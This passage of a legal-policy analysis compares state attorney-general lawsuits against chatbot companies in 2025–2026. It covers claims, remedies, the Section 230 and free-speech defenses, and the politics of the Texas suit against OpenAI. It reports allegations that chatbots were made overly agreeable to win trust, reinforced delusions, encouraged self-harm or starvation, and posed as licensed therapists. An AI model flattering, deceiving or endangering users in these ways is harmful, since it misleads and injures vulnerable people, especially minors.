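The quarrel fits the record of Alabama and Montana quite well. Both missed the first three bipartisan letters of 2025 and signed the Republican letters to Meta and OpenAI. They also signed the December letter, which Pennsylvania attributed to a coalition of states in an announcement that didn't mention NAAG. Neither Alabama nor Montana is on the November 2026 list in the Character.AI case, where NAAG's bankruptcy lawyers had helped with the first filing. Texas has the same record, except that it didn't sign the December letter.

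States could still sign NAAG's letters after leaving the association. Kelley Drye's *Three State AGs to Leave the National Association of Attorneys General* noted at the time that Alabama had kept signing them after its departure. All four states that left signed the 2023 letter, and Missouri signed in August 2025, so if the quarrel kept Texas away, that was Paxton's choice.

Party loyalty explains the preemption letter better than the letters about chatbots. Republicans held 28 state attorney general offices in 2025, and all 28 signed the May letter to Meta. Only 11 of them signed the November preemption letter, which opposed a ban that Trump wanted, so Texas was with most of its party in not signing. But 24 of the 28 signed the August letter about children, and 21 signed the December letter. Two of the December letter's four leaders, in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, were Republicans.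 A Republican attorney general could evidently sign the August or December letter without much political risk.

Another possibility is that Texas didn't want to commit itself to a position while it was investigating Meta and Character.AI. A lawyer preparing a case may reasonably prefer not to adopt accusations drafted by 40 other offices. But Illinois was investigating Character.AI when it helped lead the August letter, and Kentucky signed the December letter a month before suing the company.

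The least likely explanation is that Texas objected to what the letters demanded. Tennessee and North Carolina helped lead the August letter but did not sign December's, and neither did California. A missing signature therefore doesn't show that a state is indifferent to chatbot safety. Texas has since asked a court to impose outside review on OpenAI's new models, a much harsher demand than the testing and warnings in the December letter. Paxton seems willing to make severe demands of AI companies but seems to prefer making them alone or with other Republicans.

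## How do Texas's arguments and targets compare with those of other states?

By the time Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026, at least eleven other states had brought lawsuits involving chatbots, ten of them under Republican attorneys general. Most of these states argue, as Texas does, that a company sold a dangerous product as a safe one.

| State | Filed | Defendant | Attorney general's party | Main claims |
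|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | June 30, 2025 | Snap | Republican | Addictive design, a risky chatbot, misuse of data |
| Kentucky | January 8, 2026 | Character.AI and its founders | Republican | False claims of safety, defective product, children's data |
| Florida | June 1, 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Republican | False claims of safety, harm to minors |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Republican, except Arizona's | Deception and harmful design, with privacy claims in some states |
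| Texas | October 23, 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Republican | Deception, missing protections for minors |

No court appears to have reached a final decision in any of these cases.

### What the other states did

Utah's suit is mostly about social media. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) accuses Snap of designing Snapchat to addict children and of facilitating drug sales and sextortion. Utah also alleges that Snap launched My AI, the app's built-in chatbot, despite known risks and gave users no way to opt out of the collection of sensitive data, according to East Idaho News' *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted*. The state sued under its consumer sales and privacy laws. Snap then asked a federal court to stop the state's enforcement, but Judge Jill Parrish dismissed that case in March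 2026 to avoid interfering with Utah's suit, as Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reports. Utah's suit remains in state court.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI that Texas lacked, because attorneys general supervise charities and a Delaware nonprofit based in California controls OpenAI. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure its for-profit business. On September 5, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, both Democrats, wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They said the company's safeguards had failed and asked what it was doing about them. Without filing a lawsuit, they got OpenAI to agree, among other things, that a safety committee of the nonprofit could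 stop the release of a model, and in October they let the restructuring go ahead.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that Character.AI marketed its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that some of the company's chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The state first filed a heavily redacted complaint and released the full text on October 7. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes chats in which one chatbot told a user unhappy with their appearance to starve, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. It isn't clear who produced these chats or how. A reply that a state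 investigator coaxed out of a chatbot would be weaker evidence than one that a child received unprompted. Still, Kentucky has put conversations before a court, which Texas did not do when it announced its investigations of the same company.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy five days later. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but a government can generally continue a suit to enforce its regulatory laws. It can't collect money outside the bankruptcy, however. Kentucky also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and the company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect them.

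Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI after an investigation that he had widened to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continued. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request yet.

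The eight states that sued on October 14 coordinated their complaints, but each filed in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged violence. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the attorneys general filed separately in the hope of putting their cases before local juries. However, they share a limited set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts, so a weakness in that evidence would hurt them all.

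### Deception, design, privacy and fake professionals

All the suits against OpenAI rely heavily on deception claims. Arizona's suit alleges that the company made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings. An age rating is a good target for a deception claim because it is a specific statement to parents that a court can compare with the company's own tests.

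Arizona also claims that OpenAI acted unfairly by designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks. A state can win an unfairness claim without proving deception. The general ban in Texas's DTPA covers only deception, so Texas has to show that OpenAI misled people about the design or withheld something about it. Arkansas has even more ways to win because it also claims negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Kentucky likewise claims that Character.AI's products are defective.

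Several states have made more use of their privacy laws than Texas has. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. It also relies on a rule that bars companies from using design features to significantly extend a minor's time on a service without consent. Arkansas relies on a statute that protects teenagers' data as well as younger children's. Texas began investigating Character.AI under its own privacy law in 2024 but has not sued a chatbot company under that law. One obstacle is the law's cure period, which gives companies 30 days to fix violations before the state can sue. Utah faced a similar requirement. It wrote to Snap in May 2025 and sued the next month, alleging that Snap had fixed nothing.

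The states disagree most about professional advice. Texas investigated Meta and Character.AI because their chatbots allegedly claimed to be licensed therapists, and Kentucky makes a similar allegation about "psychologists" and "doctors" on Character.AI. Arizona goes further and argues that it is unfair to offer "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice at all. Texas and Kentucky's narrower claim seems much sounder. An invented license helps nobody, but many people, including those who can't afford a doctor or lawyer, benefit from asking a chatbot about a symptom or a lease. Arizona's theory could make a company liable for useful answers even if it was honest about where they came from.

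### What each state wants a court to order

Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, a fifth of the Texas maximum. Iowa has also emphasized harm to older residents, which could increase its penalties, and Texas law has a similar provision. Technology companies have already faced large total penalties. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

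Florida made demands similar to Texas's two most drastic ones almost a month earlier. In its September filing, it asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). Texas would let OpenAI develop a model but would require an evaluator's approval before Texans could use it. Florida's order would restrict development itself, and so would affect users everywhere.

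Some of the October 14 suits also ask courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values. This may be the hardest demand to enforce. Researchers have no accepted test for this, so a judge would have to choose one or in effect impose a ban. The demand also has little to do with false statements about teenagers. A judge who found that OpenAI had deceived parents could order honest disclosures, better age checks and changes to how ChatGPT responds to a child in crisis without deciding anything about self-improving AI. The safety committee that California and Delaware obtained looks more workable, because its members have access to the company's models and staff. But the committee is part of OpenAI's nonprofit, so it is less independent than an evaluator who answers to a court.

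### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbot companies have two defenses that could apply in all of these states. One is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech. The other is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people post.

Neither defense works well against an ordinary deception claim. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements, such as its page for parents. The less a state's claim relies on the company's own promises, the stronger the defenses become. If Texas treats ChatGPT's replies as deceptive statements, the company can argue that the state is punishing speech. An order that keeps minors off ChatGPT would also restrict what they may read. Snap (2025)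 made a similar objection in federal court, calling Utah's threatened suit an "attempted end-run" around a ruling that had blocked the state's age-verification law on free-speech grounds. Parrish dismissed Snap's case without deciding whether the objection was right.

The two defenses are also hard to combine. To use Section 230, a company has to say that someone else supplied the content, which is nearly the opposite of claiming the replies as its own protected speech. A company could try to avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did in Megan Garcia's case.

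That case produced the best-known ruling so far. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Character.AI to raise its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to treat its chatbots' replies as speech at that early stage. She also let Garcia pursue claims that the product was defectively designed. The company had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

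OpenAI is making related arguments in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. It says that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. If the court accepts that ChatGPT isn't a product, the ruling would weaken defective-design claims like those in Arkansas. It would weaken Texas's claims less, because consumer-protection law also covers services.

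Courts have said more about Section 230 in social media cases, and some important rulings have gone against the companies. In August 2026 a federal appeals court allowed thousands of suits over addictive design to proceed against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, as KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* reports. KNRS's *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed* (2026) adds that the court rejected the companies' claim of immunity. A Utah state judge had earlier rejected the same defense when refusing to dismiss that state's suit against TikTok. These rulings should help the states against chatbot companies, which have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than social networks. But no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies.

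### Does party make a difference?

Attorneys general of both parties describe the danger to children in much the same way. Two Republicans, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, and two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, led a joint letter in August 2025. All four told companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". When the letter was released, Wilson objected to Silicon Valley using "our kids as lab rats" (South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs* (2025)), and Raoul said that "Children are not guinea pigs" (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025)).

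The attorneys general differ somewhat in emphasis. Wilson warned that chatbots might "undermine families", while Raoul discussed a mental health crisis among teenagers and, in the later bankruptcy case, the privacy of all users. Paxton's language is closer to Wilson's. He usually presents his cases as a defense of Texas children and their parents against Big Tech, and his office's release on the OpenAI suit complained that minors were using ChatGPT "with no parental oversight". The release also blamed the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes", a criticism that could have come from a Democrat. Uthmeier puts more weight on the technology itself. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate the technology. Bonta and Jennings, whose authority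 over OpenAI comes from its status as a charity, reminded the company of its charitable duties.

Party is a better guide to which attorneys general have sued. Republicans brought nine of the ten state suits against OpenAI, and Kris Mayes of Arizona, a Democrat, brought the other. Democratic offices have mostly investigated instead, and New York leads the large multistate inquiry into the company. The difference may reflect timing more than conviction, and several more Democrats could sue OpenAI when that investigation ends. Attorneys general of both parties investigated Meta together before suing it in 2023, and New Mexico, which won the verdict against Meta, has a Democratic attorney general.

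### Grok, Musk and the timing of the Texas suit

Texas's choice of target has drawn more suspicion than its legal arguments have. Klibanoff reported that California was investigating sexual deepfakes users had made with Grok, some from photographs of children, but that Texas had taken no action against Elon Musk, who backed Paxton's campaign. Texas instead sued Musk's competitor eleven days before the election.

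There are innocent explanations for suing OpenAI and not xAI. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, and eight states had sued OpenAI nine days earlier, most of them led by Republicans who were not running against James Talarico. A deception case over Grok might also be harder to build, since xAI openly advertised a mode for explicit content. It is harder to explain why Texas apparently did not investigate xAI at all, when it had announced investigations of fifteen companies at once in 2024. Texas may have sent xAI a demand without announcing it, but it announced its demands to Meta and Character.AI.

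OpenAI has hinted at a complaint about fairness too, though in response to the other eight states. It said it wanted AI policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The use of private lawyers raises a separate concern. Texas hired Tony Buzbee, Paxton's impeachment lawyer, and Ashley Keller, who often represents the state. Hiring specialists is reasonable in a case against a company with OpenAI's resources, but appointing Paxton's personal lawyer looks like patronage. If outside firms receive a share of the money recovered, they also have a reason to prefer a large payment to a safer product. Paxton's office does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism about Musk, the timing or the lawyers. The evidence supports a suspicion of favoritism but doesn't prove it, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

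### Who inherits the Texas cases?

*Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Paxton lost the November 3 Senate race to Talarico, the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator from Dallas, defeated Republican Mayes Middleton and will succeed Paxton as attorney general in January 2027.

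The OpenAI suit belongs to the state, so it doesn't end when Paxton leaves. Johnson can continue, narrow, settle or drop it, and can replace the outside lawyers. He also inherits whatever remains of the investigations of Meta and Character.AI. San Angelo LIVE!'s *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General’s Office for Democrats* (2026) reports that he promised during the campaign to concentrate on duties such as consumer protection, but he seems to have made no public commitment about the AI cases. A consumer-protection lawyer would have good reason to keep the DTPA count. The SCOPE Act count and the demand for control over new models would be easier to give up in a settlement.
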